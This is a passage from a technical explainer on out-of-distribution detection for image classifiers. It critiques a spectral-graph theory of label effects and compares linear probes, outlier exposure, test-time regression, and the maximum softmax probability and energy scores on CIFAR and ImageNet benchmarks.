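- The ID views are sparsely connected without labels, which makes $\lVert\tilde A\rVert_F$ small.
- Each ID view has strong connections to the labelled data, which makes the $q_i$ large.

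Sparse ID connections hardly matter in the formula. The eigenvalues of a normalized matrix lie between −1 and 1, so $\lVert\tilde A\rVert_F^2$ cannot exceed $N$. With 50,000 views, this squared norm can change the term in parentheses by at most 0.001%.

### A simulation with 120 ID points

Du and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial graph with three ID classes of 40 points each. The connection strengths were 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7 within the classes and 0.1 between classes, with a little random noise. They drew the similarities between OOD and ID points at random, up to 0.5 for near OOD data and 0.2 for far OOD data. Then they used the formulas above to calculate two features per point.

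For near OOD data, labels lowered the linear probing error from 0.09 to 0. For far OOD data, the error was 0 with or without labels. After the connections within the classes were weakened to 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6, labels lowered the near OOD error from 0.16 to 0.02. This larger drop fits the prediction that labels help more when ID connections are sparse.

The simulation shows that labels can have the predicted effect in this model. It doesn't test whether real networks behave like the model, because its features came from the formulas rather than from training.

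They also compared $\mathcal G$ with the lower bound from their theorem while increasing the similarity between OOD and ID points:

| $\lVert\tilde A_{\text{OI}}\rVert_F$ | 60 | 72 | 84 | 96 | 108 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported $\mathcal G$ | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Reported bound | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

The numbers are hard to reconcile with the definitions, although the bound looks close. At a norm of 60, $\mathcal G$ equals the drop in linear probing error from 0.09 to 0, which suggests that the row lists differences between these errors. But the last value, 0.61, cannot be such a difference, because neither error can exceed 0.5.

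The formula in Theorem 2 cannot produce the reported bound either. With the simulation's values ($N=120$, $\lVert\tilde A_{\text{OI}}\rVert_F=60$, $\lVert\tilde A\rVert_F=1.20$ and $\phi_l=0.5$), the formula would require $\mathcal G$ to exceed 800,000, even with the smallest possible $q_i$, but $\mathcal G$ can never exceed 2 because $\bar R$ always lies between 0 and 2. The formula can indicate at most the direction of the effect, not its size.

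### Checks on CIFAR images

For real images, Du and colleagues took $\mathcal G$ to be the drop in their published "LP error", which is probably an average loss rather than an error rate. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, they report that $\lVert\tilde A_{\text{OI}}\rVert_F$ was 2,334 for house numbers, where labels lowered the LP error by 0.00, and 2,739 for CIFAR-10, where labels lowered it by 0.08. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the norm was 2,583 for house numbers, with a drop of 0.00, and 2,876 for CIFAR-100, with a drop of 0.14.

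Labels therefore helped more with the near OOD set both times, as predicted. But the LP error on house numbers was at most 0.02 even without labels, so it could hardly fall further. Any method that improves features would show the same pattern, whether or not the graph theory is right.

To test the prediction about sparse ID connections, they measured $\lVert\tilde A\rVert_F$ and $\mathcal G$ at several points in training, with the other CIFAR dataset as OOD data:

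| Epochs | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 as ID: $\lVert\tilde A\rVert_F$ | 20,191 | 19,549 | 18,939 | 16,073 | 15,509 | 14,810 |
| CIFAR-100 as ID: $\mathcal G$ | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10 as ID: $\lVert\tilde A\rVert_F$ | 19,873 | 19,762 | 17,539 | 16,640 | 15,982 | 15,361 |
| CIFAR-10 as ID: $\mathcal G$ | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

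As Du and colleagues note, $\mathcal G$ tends to rise as the norm falls. However, the norm in the table cannot be the one in the theorem. The theorem's graph depends only on the images and the ways of altering them, so training cannot change it. The table's values are also too large, since the norm of a normalized matrix for 50,000 images is at most $\sqrt{50{,}000}\approx224$. The values probably measure how similar the network's features are for different training images. If so, a typical similarity fell from about 0.4 to 0.3 on CIFAR-100.

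Even if we accept these norms, the formula does not explain the results. With $N=50{,}000$, the fall from 20,191 to 14,810 raises the term in parentheses by about 4%, but $\mathcal G$ grew ninefold. A simpler explanation is that a network needs time to learn from labels, so their effect grows with training.

### Problems with the proof

Proving that labels lower the upper bound would not show that they lower the error, because the bound and the error can rank representations in opposite orders. In the previous section, for example, the five images with features from 0 to 20 have a higher bound than the Gaussian clouds at $d=2$ but a lower error.

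The proof also assumes that labels change the graph only slightly. It estimates the change in $\bar R$ by multiplying its derivative at $\phi_l=0$ by $\phi_l$, which is accurate only for very small label weights. The labels had a large weight in the CIFAR experiments. For CIFAR-10, Du and colleagues used $\phi_u=0.5$ and $\phi_l=0.25$. Each of the ten classes adds a total edge weight of $\phi_l$, so label edges make up $2.5/3$, or 83%, of the graph's total weight. For CIFAR-100, with $\phi_u=3$ and $\phi_l=0.0225$, the share is 43%.

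Both theorems assume that the label vectors $q_i$ lie in the span of the top $k$ eigenvectors. This would be a moderate assumption by itself, but the proof also requires

$$V_k\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,V_k^\top q_i=q_i .$$

The left side is $q_i$ with each eigenvector component divided by its eigenvalue. It equals $q_i$ only if every eigenvalue involved is 1. In a normalized graph whose views all have the same total weight, as the proof assumes, eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1 are constant on each connected piece of the graph. If the graph without labels is connected, every view must therefore be equally likely to come from a Ragdoll photograph, and the labels carry no information about the views. The simulated graph is connected and its labels are informative, so it violates the assumption.

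Theorem 2 also needs a large spectral gap, with the $k$-th eigenvalue more than $k$ times the next one. Du and colleagues report the largest ratio between consecutive eigenvalues in each matrix: 872 in the simulation, 7,741 for CIFAR-10 and 8,835 for CIFAR-100. But the gap has to occur at the $k$ that the network uses, which is 2 in the simulation. Without the noise, the simulation's three leading eigenvalues are 1, 0.484 and 0.449, which reproduce the reported norm of 1.20. The second is only 1.08 times the third, but the theorem needs a ratio above 2, so the ratio of 872 must occur later in the list.

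The most serious problem is an inequality that points the wrong way. Let $B$ be the rate at which labels change the products between the images' features, and let $Y$ hold the ID and OOD labels as in the least-squares bound. The proof uses

$$\mathrm{Tr}(B\,YY^\top)\ \geq\ \mathrm{Tr}(B)\,\mathrm{Tr}(YY^\top).$$

Suppose there are two ID images and one OOD image, and labels only push the two ID images apart, so that $B=vv^\top$ with $v=(1,-1,0)$. The left side is 0, because this change does not help distinguish ID from OOD, but the right side is $2\times3=6$. The proof in effect counts any separation between ID classes as separation from OOD data. A standard inequality, which the paper cites elsewhere in the proof, uses the smallest eigenvalue of $YY^\top$ instead of its trace. With more than two images that eigenvalue is zero, so the step would give no positive lower bound.

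### Equal similarity, opposite effects

The graph model is still useful without the theorems, because we can calculate the features and the best probe exactly for small graphs. Calculations on such graphs show that labels can raise the error as well as lower it.

Suppose half of the Ragdolls and half of the Sphynxes were photographed indoors, and the rest outdoors. This gives four equally common groups of ID images, and we can treat each group as one vertex. Without labels, the normalized similarity is 0.6 within a group, 0.2 between groups that share only the setting, 0.15 between groups that share only the breed, and 0.05 between groups that share neither. One eigenvector is the same for all groups and has eigenvalue 1. Another, with eigenvalue 0.6, distinguishes indoors from outdoors, and a third, with eigenvalue 0.5, distinguishes the breeds. With $k=2$, the network learns only the first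 two, so its representation doesn't distinguish the breeds.

Adding breed labels until they make up a third of the total edge weight leaves the breed eigenvalue at 0.5 but lowers the setting eigenvalue to 0.4. The network now keeps the breed and discards the setting.

Consider two kinds of OOD cats. Birmans have a similarity of one half to each of the two Ragdoll groups and none to the Sphynxes. Scottish Folds, all photographed indoors, have a similarity of one half to each of the two indoor groups and none to the outdoor ones. The formula for OOD features gives these values for the feature that is not constant:

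| Images | Setting feature, without labels | Breed feature, with labels |
|---|---|---|
| ID groups | −0.39 and 0.39 | −0.35 and 0.35 |
| Birmans | 0 | 0.71 |
| Scottish Folds | 0.65 | 0 |

A threshold can separate the OOD images from the ID images if their value lies beyond both ID groups. If their value is 0, they lie between the two groups, so any flat boundary that puts the OOD images on one side puts half of the ID images there too. With equal numbers of ID and OOD images, the best probe has an error of 25%. Labels therefore lower the error from 25% to 0 for Birmans and raise it from 0 to 25% for Scottish Folds.

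Both kinds of cat have the same $\lVert\tilde A_{\text{OI}}\rVert_F$, the same ID graph and the same labels, so the three conditions from Theorem 2 do not distinguish the two cases. The effect of labels depends on whether the OOD images stand out in a pattern that labels strengthen or in one that labels push out of the top $k$. A real network has more features, so it may keep both patterns, but labels can still weaken one relative to the other.

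The switch happens when label edges exceed a sixth of the total weight. Below that share, the network keeps the setting and the probe's error does not change. A calculation at zero label weight cannot detect the switch. With a large spectral gap, the switch would require more label weight but could still happen.

Wang and Li found a similar competition in their example of angels, tigers and pandas. They let $\alpha$ be the chance that an alteration changes the style of an image but not its class, and $\beta$ the chance that it changes the class but not the style. With the edge weights they chose and labels on the sketches, the top three eigenvectors separate angels from tigers if $\tfrac98\alpha>\beta$. A class probe trained on sketches then makes no mistakes on paintings. If $\tfrac98\alpha<\beta$, the eigenvectors separate sketches from paintings instead, and painted angels and tigers get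 identical features. Without labels, class and style play symmetric roles in the graph, so the dividing line would be $\alpha=\beta$. Labels therefore favor class only slightly in this example.

Their graph, unlike that of Du and colleagues, includes unlabelled OOD images during training. The pandas have their own eigenvector whether class or style dominates, so a flat boundary can separate them from the ID images.

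## Does a probe trained on one kind of unfamiliar data recognise another?

An ID-versus-OOD probe is trained on one kind of unfamiliar data, but a deployed system may receive another. For example, a probe trained to tell leopards from house numbers may classify a house cat as ID. Du and colleagues tested this on CIFAR images by comparing matched probes, which were trained and tested on the same kind of OOD data, with mismatched probes, which were trained on one kind and tested on another. The mismatched probes did far worse than the matched ones when CIFAR-100 was the ID data, but almost as well when CIFAR-10 was.

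### Results with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data

Du and colleagues trained two versions of their network on CIFAR-100, one with class labels and one without, and fitted linear probes to the frozen features. They trained each matched probe on part of an OOD dataset and tested it on the rest. They trained the mismatched probes on 300,000 random images and tested them on the same OOD datasets. The table gives the average AUROC over three runs, in percent. "Labels" refers only to the class labels used to train the network, since every probe needs images marked "ID" or "OOD".

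| OOD data | Matched, no labels | Matched, labels | Mismatched, no labels | Mismatched, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.96 | 99.97 | 77.09 | 82.97 |
| Textures | 99.80 | 99.86 | 70.94 | 75.15 |
| Scenery (Places365) | 99.98 | 99.99 | 79.85 | 85.03 |
| Scenes, resized (LSUN) | 99.95 | 99.91 | 77.57 | 82.71 |
| Scenes, cropped (LSUN) | 99.20 | 99.35 | 83.43 | 89.49 |
| CIFAR-10 (near OOD) | 85.93 | 89.01 | 55.42 | 67.72 |

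The matched probes separated all the far OOD sets from the in-distribution data almost perfectly. For house numbers, changing only the probe's training data lowered the AUROC from 99.96% to 77.09% and raised the FPR95 from 0.09% to 76%. The features were unchanged, so they still contained the information needed to separate house numbers from the in-distribution data, but the mismatched probe had not learned to use it.

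On CIFAR-10, when the network had trained without labels, the mismatched probe's FPR95 was 94.5%, barely better than the 95% expected from random scoring. Training with labels raised the AUROC by 12.3 points for the mismatched probe but only 3.1 points for the matched one. The 3.1-point gain is uncertain because there were only three runs and the standard deviations were 1.7 and 1.0 points.

The Gaussian formulas used earlier to compare the measures can convert these AUROCs into rough error rates. With labels and equal numbers of ID and OOD images, an AUROC of 89.0% on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an error of about 19%. The mismatched probe's AUROC of 67.7% corresponds to an error of about 37%, even with the best threshold for CIFAR-10.

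### Distance and direction

A simple model shows how a probe can fail on data that its features separate well. Suppose the ID data, training outliers and test outliers form three Gaussian clouds with the same covariance. Rescale the features so that each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Let $a$ be the vector from the ID mean to the training-outlier mean, and $b$ the vector from the ID mean to the test-outlier mean.

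The best probe for the training outliers has weights that point along $a$, so only the part of $b$ that lies along $a$ affects its ranking of the test images. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the two vectors, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert b\rVert\cos\varphi}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

A matched probe has an angle of $\varphi=0$, so its AUROC depends only on the distance $\lVert b\rVert$. At a distance of 4, the AUROC is 99.8%. For a mismatched probe at the same distance, it falls to 92.1% at an angle of 60°, 69% at 80° and 50% at 90°. Beyond 90°, the probe ranks the test outliers as more familiar than the ID data.

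Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space are usually within a few degrees of perpendicular. A probe trained on one kind of unfamiliar data can therefore recognise another only if both kinds move the features in partly the same direction.

In this model, the unlabelled results for house numbers correspond to an angle of about 77°. For CIFAR-10, labels increase the distance by 14%, from 1.52 to 1.73, but nearly triple the cosine of the angle, from 0.13 to 0.37. Most of the 12.3-point gain would come from the change in direction. Real features are not Gaussian, so these figures are only illustrative.

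Du and colleagues prove theorems only about matched probes, since linear probing error is the lowest error of any probe on the data being tested. They take the mismatched probes' gains as evidence that their theory applies more generally, but a theory of mismatched probes would also have to predict the angle.

### Results with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data

The mismatched probes did much better when CIFAR-10 was the ID data:

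| OOD data | Matched, no labels | Matched, labels | Mismatched, no labels | Mismatched, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.98 | 99.98 | 91.71 | 98.43 |
| Textures | 99.96 | 99.80 | 98.13 | 97.60 |
| Scenery (Places365) | 99.91 | 99.68 | 96.18 | 97.01 |
| Scenes, resized (LSUN) | 99.78 | 99.78 | 96.87 | 97.94 |
| Scenes, cropped (LSUN) | 99.80 | 99.65 | 97.93 | 98.44 |
| CIFAR-100 (near OOD) | 89.29 | 92.83 | 86.65 | 92.42 |

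With labels, the mismatched probe was 0.4 points behind the matched one on the near OOD set. The gap was 21.3 points when CIFAR-100 was the ID data and CIFAR-10 was the OOD data.

One possible reason is that CIFAR-100 resembles a random collection of images more than CIFAR-10 does. It contains flowers, furniture, insects and trees, while CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles. A probe trained on random images would then detect CIFAR-100 well but CIFAR-10 poorly. The features also came from different layers for the two datasets, which may contribute to the difference.

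These results also complicate the claim that labels help most with near OOD data. For the mismatched probes, labels raised the AUROC by 6.7 points on house numbers and by 5.8 points on CIFAR-100. The matched probes gained more on the near OOD set, but they had almost no room to improve on the far ones.

### The "LP error" column

The "LP error" that Du and colleagues report alongside AUROC is probably an average loss rather than an error rate, since one value exceeds 1. If it is cross-entropy, a probe that always gave "ID" and "OOD" a probability of 50% each would score $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Ten of the twelve mismatched values for CIFAR-100 are higher, including 0.72 for cropped scenes with labels, where the AUROC was 89.5%.

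A probe can rank images well and still have a high loss if its threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose the training outliers lie 6 standard deviations from the ID mean, so the probe puts its threshold at 3. If the test outliers lie only 2 standard deviations away in the same direction, the AUROC is 92.1%, but the probe labels 84% of the test outliers "ID". Its balanced error is 42%, although a threshold at 1 would lower it to 15.9%. Cross-entropy also penalizes the probe more when it assigns a high probability to the wrong label.

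The hardest data can differ between the two columns. For the network trained on CIFAR-100 without labels, the mismatched probe has its highest LP error on textures but its lowest AUROC on CIFAR-10. AUROC is safer to compare across papers because its definition is standard and a misplaced threshold does not affect it.

### Nearest neighbours and the effect of labels

Du and colleagues also applied the nearest-neighbour score to the same features, using the 25th-nearest training image. Its AUROC, in percent, was:

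| OOD data | CIFAR-100 as ID, no labels | CIFAR-100 as ID, labels | CIFAR-10 as ID, no labels | CIFAR-10 as ID, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 93.85 | 86.31 | 88.08 | 97.82 |
| Textures | 61.68 | 81.11 | 78.29 | 92.89 |
| Scenery (Places365) | 70.68 | 85.28 | 86.91 | 92.65 |
| Scenes, resized (LSUN) | 57.91 | 85.89 | 85.89 | 92.81 |
| Scenes, cropped (LSUN) | 75.50 | 83.23 | 93.21 | 94.97 |
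| The other CIFAR dataset | 58.57 | 74.31 | 81.97 | 90.94 |

Without labels and with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the matched probe detects scenery images with an AUROC of 99.98%, but nearest neighbours reaches only 70.7%. A linear boundary separates the scenery images from the CIFAR-100 images almost perfectly, yet many scenery images lie no farther from the training images than CIFAR-100 test images do.

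For house numbers, the effect of labels depended on the measure. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, labels lowered the nearest-neighbour AUROC from 93.9% to 86.3% and raised the FPR95 from 27% to 55%. The matched probe did no worse, and the mismatched probe improved by 5.9 points. Labels may have shrunk the difference between house numbers and CIFAR-100 relative to other variation in the features, which a linear probe can offset with larger weights but the nearest-neighbour score cannot.

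The nearest-neighbour gains from labels were not always largest for near OOD data. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, labels raised the AUROC by 28.0 points on resized scenes and 19.4 on textures, but by 15.7 on CIFAR-10, which is near OOD. Whether labels help can also depend on the metric. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, labels improved the AUROC on cropped scenes from 93.2% to 95.0% but worsened the FPR95 from 26% to 36%.

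A probe trained on the wrong kind of outlier can do worse than nearest neighbours, which uses no outlier examples. This happened on five of the six OOD sets for the CIFAR-100 network trained with labels. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the mismatched probe did better than nearest neighbours on all six, whether or not the network was trained with labels.

### Training the network on many outliers

Engineers can also use outliers to train the network itself. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took trained classifiers and fine-tuned them to be unsure about a large collection of outliers. They minimized

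$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[H(\mathcal U; f(x'))\right].$$

Here $f_y(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class of an ID image $x$, and $x'$ is an outlier. The second term is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over the classes and the network's output, so it is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the image experiments. After fine-tuning, a low highest class probability signals an unfamiliar input.

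Training the network itself on outliers differs from linear probing because the features change, so the network can learn distinctions it previously lacked. But both methods raise the question of whether what is learned from one set of outliers applies to others. For the CIFAR networks, Hendrycks and colleagues trained with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web images, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR, and tested on other datasets.

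With CIFAR-100 as ID data, outlier exposure raised the average AUROC over eight OOD sets from 73.1% to 87.9%. Three of the eight sets were artificial patterns such as random noise, but the method also helped with photographs, such as those of house numbers, where the AUROC rose from 71.4% to 86.9%. On CIFAR-10, it rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%.

The opposite direction worked better, as it did for the mismatched probes. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 87.9% to 93.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues used top-class probabilities for both datasets, so a difference between feature layers cannot explain the asymmetry in their results. The content of the images more likely explains at least part of it.

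Outliers from many classes helped more than outliers from a few. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and measured AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. AUPR also rewards good ranking, but it depends on how common OOD images are. Average AUPR was 78.5% with 10 outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. The number of images mattered less, as using only 50,000 images from the web collection barely lowered performance.

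Artificial outliers were less useful. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to ID images, the classifier memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of OOD data. They also tried images from a generative network trained to produce examples close to the classifier's decision boundary. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, these raised the average AUROC from 67.2% to 69.3%, while further training on real outliers raised it to 77.9%.

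Outliers used in training do not always have to resemble the test data. A classifier of house numbers became better at detecting emojis after exposure to natural photographs, with the AUROC rising from 96.4% to 99.8%. Giving extra weight to difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest test images but slightly worsened detection of noise.

### Training on a handful of outliers

A few examples can be enough if they come from the right classes and the representation is good. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100. This network processes an image as a sequence of patches and had already trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet. They then computed features for every training image and added the features of a few CIFAR-10 images.

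They then trained a linear classifier with 110 outputs, one for each class in the two datasets. They used the total probability of the 100 ID classes as the score. With one outlier per outlier class, the training data contained 50,000 ID images and 10 outliers, so their balancing formula repeated each outlier 500 times.

The AUROC on CIFAR-10 test images was:

| Outliers per class | Without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 | With fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 |
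|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.73% | 98.70% |
| 2 | 92.94% | 99.02% |
| 3 | 93.25% | 99.16% |
| 10 | 95.73% | 99.46% |
| 100 | 97.70% | 99.67% |

The best method that used no outliers, a Mahalanobis distance, had an AUROC of 96.2% on the fine-tuned network. Ten outlier images were therefore enough to remove about two thirds of its ranking errors. When the authors did the task themselves, their AUROC was about 96%.

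This design is matched because the outliers come from the same ten classes as the OOD test images. Each of the 110 outputs is linear, but adding up the probabilities of 100 classes produces a curved boundary between ID and OOD, so this is not quite an ID-versus-OOD linear probe.

Du and colleagues' matched probes reached only 89.0%, even though they were trained on thousands of labelled CIFAR-10 images. The extra flexibility of a 110-class classifier may explain part of the difference, but the representation probably matters more. The transformer's earlier training included photographs of cats, dogs and trucks, so these classes were new only to the CIFAR-100 task.

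Fort and colleagues repeated the experiment with DNA from bacteria. The ID data came from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the OOD data from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Adding a few examples from the 60 classes raised the AUROC from 76.7% to 88.5%. The classifier here had a hidden layer, so the result does not measure linear separation.

The same paper reports that the names of the outlier classes can replace example images. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, can compare an image with a list of class names. With only the CIFAR-100 names, its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 was 69.5%. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 names raised it to 94.7%. This method needs no outlier images, but it does require knowing the outlier classes in advance.

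### Learning from unlabelled test images

A detector can also learn from the unfamiliar images it receives, even if nobody labels them. In 2024, Fan, Liu and colleagues, in *Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed collecting a batch of test images and giving each a post-hoc score $s_i$, such as its top-class probability. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the score from the image's features $z_i$:

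$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\left(s_i-z_i^\top\beta\right)^2.$$

The prediction $z_i^\top\hat\beta$ replaces the original score. If an unusual image receives a high top-class probability, the regression can correct that score using the other images in the batch. Like a matched probe, the method finds a direction in feature space from the test data, but it uses imperfect scores in place of the true ID and OOD labels.

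With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the regression raised the average AUROC of the top-class probability from 75.7% to 84.5% over six far OOD sets. A second version first discarded the 20% of images that fit the linear trend worst and reached 87.1%. When images arrived in batches of 32 and the regression was updated after each batch, the AUROC was 83.3%.

The approach depends on the quality of the original score. ODIN, a variant of the top-class probability, slightly alters each image before scoring it. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, regression on ODIN scores lowered the AUROC from 91.0% to 86.1%.

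Fan and colleagues proved that the regression can recover a perfect ranking if the errors in the scores are small enough. They assumed that some weighted sum of the features places every ID image above every OOD image by a fixed margin, which means the linear probing error is zero. The error is close to zero for the far OOD sets in the matched experiments, but not for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

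### Interpreting a matched or mismatched result

A matched probe measures how well a flat boundary can separate ID data from one known kind of OOD data, while a mismatched probe measures how well a boundary learned from one set of outliers works on another. A mismatched probe's AUROC depends on the representation, the training outliers and the test outliers, so it means little unless the paper names both sets of outliers.

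Reporting both matched and mismatched results helps to find the cause of a failure. On house numbers, the matched AUROC was high and the mismatched one was low, so better training outliers could improve the detector without any change to the network. On CIFAR-10, even the matched probe made many mistakes, which better outliers alone could not have fixed with a frozen network and a linear boundary.

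## How does the probe compare with maximum softmax probability and the energy score?

A matched probe usually separates OOD images from ID images much better than the two best-known post-hoc scores, maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the energy score. In one test with ImageNet as the ID data and a difficult set of new classes as the OOD data, the probe had an AUROC of 96.8%, while both scores had AUROCs near 72%. But the probe had trained on labelled examples of the new classes, and neither score uses any OOD examples.

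### Maximum softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using a classifier's top-class probability as a detector. If $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$ are the logits that the classifier computes for image $x$, the score is

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x)=\max_i\ \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

A low value suggests an unfamiliar image.

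Hendrycks and Gimpel knew that softmax probabilities are poor measures of confidence. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top-class probability of 91%. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) still separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because detection depends only on how the inputs rank, and most digits received an even higher probability than the noise.

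MSP detected photographs of scenes as OOD with an AUROC of 95% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 91% for a CIFAR-100 classifier. It did worse when the OOD data resembled the training data. For a classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics, MSP detected posts on five other topics with an AUROC of 75%. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, it detected words from weblogs with an AUROC of 61%.

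The same paper uses MSP to find a classifier's mistakes on familiar data. On CIFAR-100, MSP ranked correctly classified images above misclassified ones with an AUROC of 87%. This complicates OOD detection. A blurred photo of a leopard that could also be a tiger gets a low MSP, so a threshold that rejects house cats will also reject some difficult leopards.

### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also depends on the overall size of the logits:

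$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f_i(x)}.$$

Their general formula rescales the logits by a temperature, which is 1 here. The largest logit usually contributes most of the sum, so the energy is close to minus that logit. Unfamiliar images tend to have smaller logits and therefore higher energy.

The two scores are closely related. Taking the logarithm of MSP gives

$$\log \mathrm{MSP}(x)=f_{\max}(x)-\log\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f_i(x)}=f_{\max}(x)+E(x),$$

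where $f_{\max}(x)$ is the largest logit. On familiar images, the largest logit tends to be higher and the energy lower, so the two terms partly cancel. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes MSP the weaker score.

Three sets of logits show the difference:

| Logits | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 0.9999 | −10.0 |
| 3, −7, −7 | 0.9999 | −3.0 |
| 10, 9.9, 0 | 0.52 | −10.6 |

The first two rows differ only by a shift of 7 in every logit. The shift cancels out of the softmax, so MSP is the same, but the energy rises by 7. Liu and colleagues give a similar example from a real CIFAR-10 classifier. Its MSP was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for an image of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

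MSP and the energy score rank the image in the third row differently. The classifier can hardly choose between two classes, so MSP is low, which marks the image as unfamiliar. Its energy is the lowest of the three, which marks it as the most familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a difference in sign. If the largest logit stays fixed, raising the other logits makes an image look more familiar by energy and less familiar by MSP. A third score, MaxLogit, uses only the largest logit.

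### Why familiar images should have low energy

Liu and colleagues explain the low energy of familiar images by the way classifiers train. Suppose an image belongs to class $y$ and the classifier gives class $i$ the probability $p_i$. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ on the logits raises the logit of the true class by $\eta(1-p_y)$ and lowers each other logit by $\eta p_i$. The energy then changes by approximately

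$$-\eta\Bigl[p_y(1-p_y)-\sum_{i\neq y}p_i^2\Bigr].$$

When three classes have probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the energy falls by $0.14\eta$ if the first class is correct and rises by $0.56\eta$ if the second is. Training on an image therefore lowers its energy once the classifier classifies it correctly.

The paper also makes the stronger claim that energy is "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the input". An energy-based model defines a density proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$, but training an ordinary classifier does not fit that density to the data. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not its probabilities, so the training loss stays the same. Two classifiers could therefore have the same loss on every image and assign very different energies.

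Standard training does restrict these shifts. The changes that a gradient step makes to the final layer's weights sum to zero across the classes, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, removes most of what the classes' weights had in common at the start. The average logit then ends up nearly the same for every image, so the first two rows of the table, with averages of 3.3 and −3.7, are unlikely to come from the same classifier. If the average logit is zero, the energy equals the average log-probability over all the classes:

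$$E(x)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i(x).$$

In such a classifier, the energy contains no information beyond the full list of probabilities. Unlike MSP, it depends on all of them, including the very small ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether those small probabilities help detect unfamiliar images.

### MSP and energy across architectures

In the original experiments, replacing maximum softmax probability with the energy score reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's average FPR95 over six far OOD sets from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on the textures and house numbers sets. Energy improved the ranking mainly near the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

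Later comparisons on ImageNet are less favourable to the energy score. The table gives average AUROC in percent. The sources used different OOD sets, so only the two scores within a row are directly comparable. The ResNets, RegNet, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNetV2 are convolutional networks, and ViT and Swin are transformers.

| Classifier | Source | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Gursoy and Mansard | 80.6 | 82.7 |
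| ResNet-50 | *CORE* | 78.8 | 82.0 |
| ResNet-50d | Shijo and colleagues | 75.7 | 73.9 |
| RegNet | Gursoy and Mansard | 87.1 | 92.1 |
| MobileNetV3 | Shijo and colleagues | 77.6 | 83.6 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Shijo and colleagues | 81.9 | 76.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Gursoy and Mansard | 79.8 | 70.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | *CORE* | 79.9 | 79.3 |
| Swin-T | Gursoy and Mansard | 81.5 | 77.3 |
| Swin-B | *CORE* | 85.0 | 84.0 |

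*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) averages the results on near and far OOD sets with equal weight. Energy leads on four of the six convolutional rows, while MSP leads on all four transformer rows. In *CORE*, however, energy had a lower FPR95 than MSP on both transformers (44.8% against 51.6% on Swin-B). A team that cares about one threshold could therefore prefer energy on a network where energy's AUROC is slightly lower.

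Architecture alone does not explain these results. The two ViT-B/16 rows have nearly the same MSP figures, but their energy figures differ by almost nine points. The OOD sets differ, which may account for some of the gap. Different weights could also contribute, because developers have trained many versions of the same architecture with different data and methods. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons for varying the architecture or the ID data along with the training. It applies 21 post-hoc detectors to 56 ImageNet versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in training strategy.

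The choice of OOD images also affects how well these scores perform. ImageNet-O contains images from new classes that ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify with high confidence, so MSP does poorly on it. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report an AUROC of 62.3% for MSP and 70.4% for energy with ResNet-50. With MobileNet, both were near chance, at 48.7% and 49.2%.

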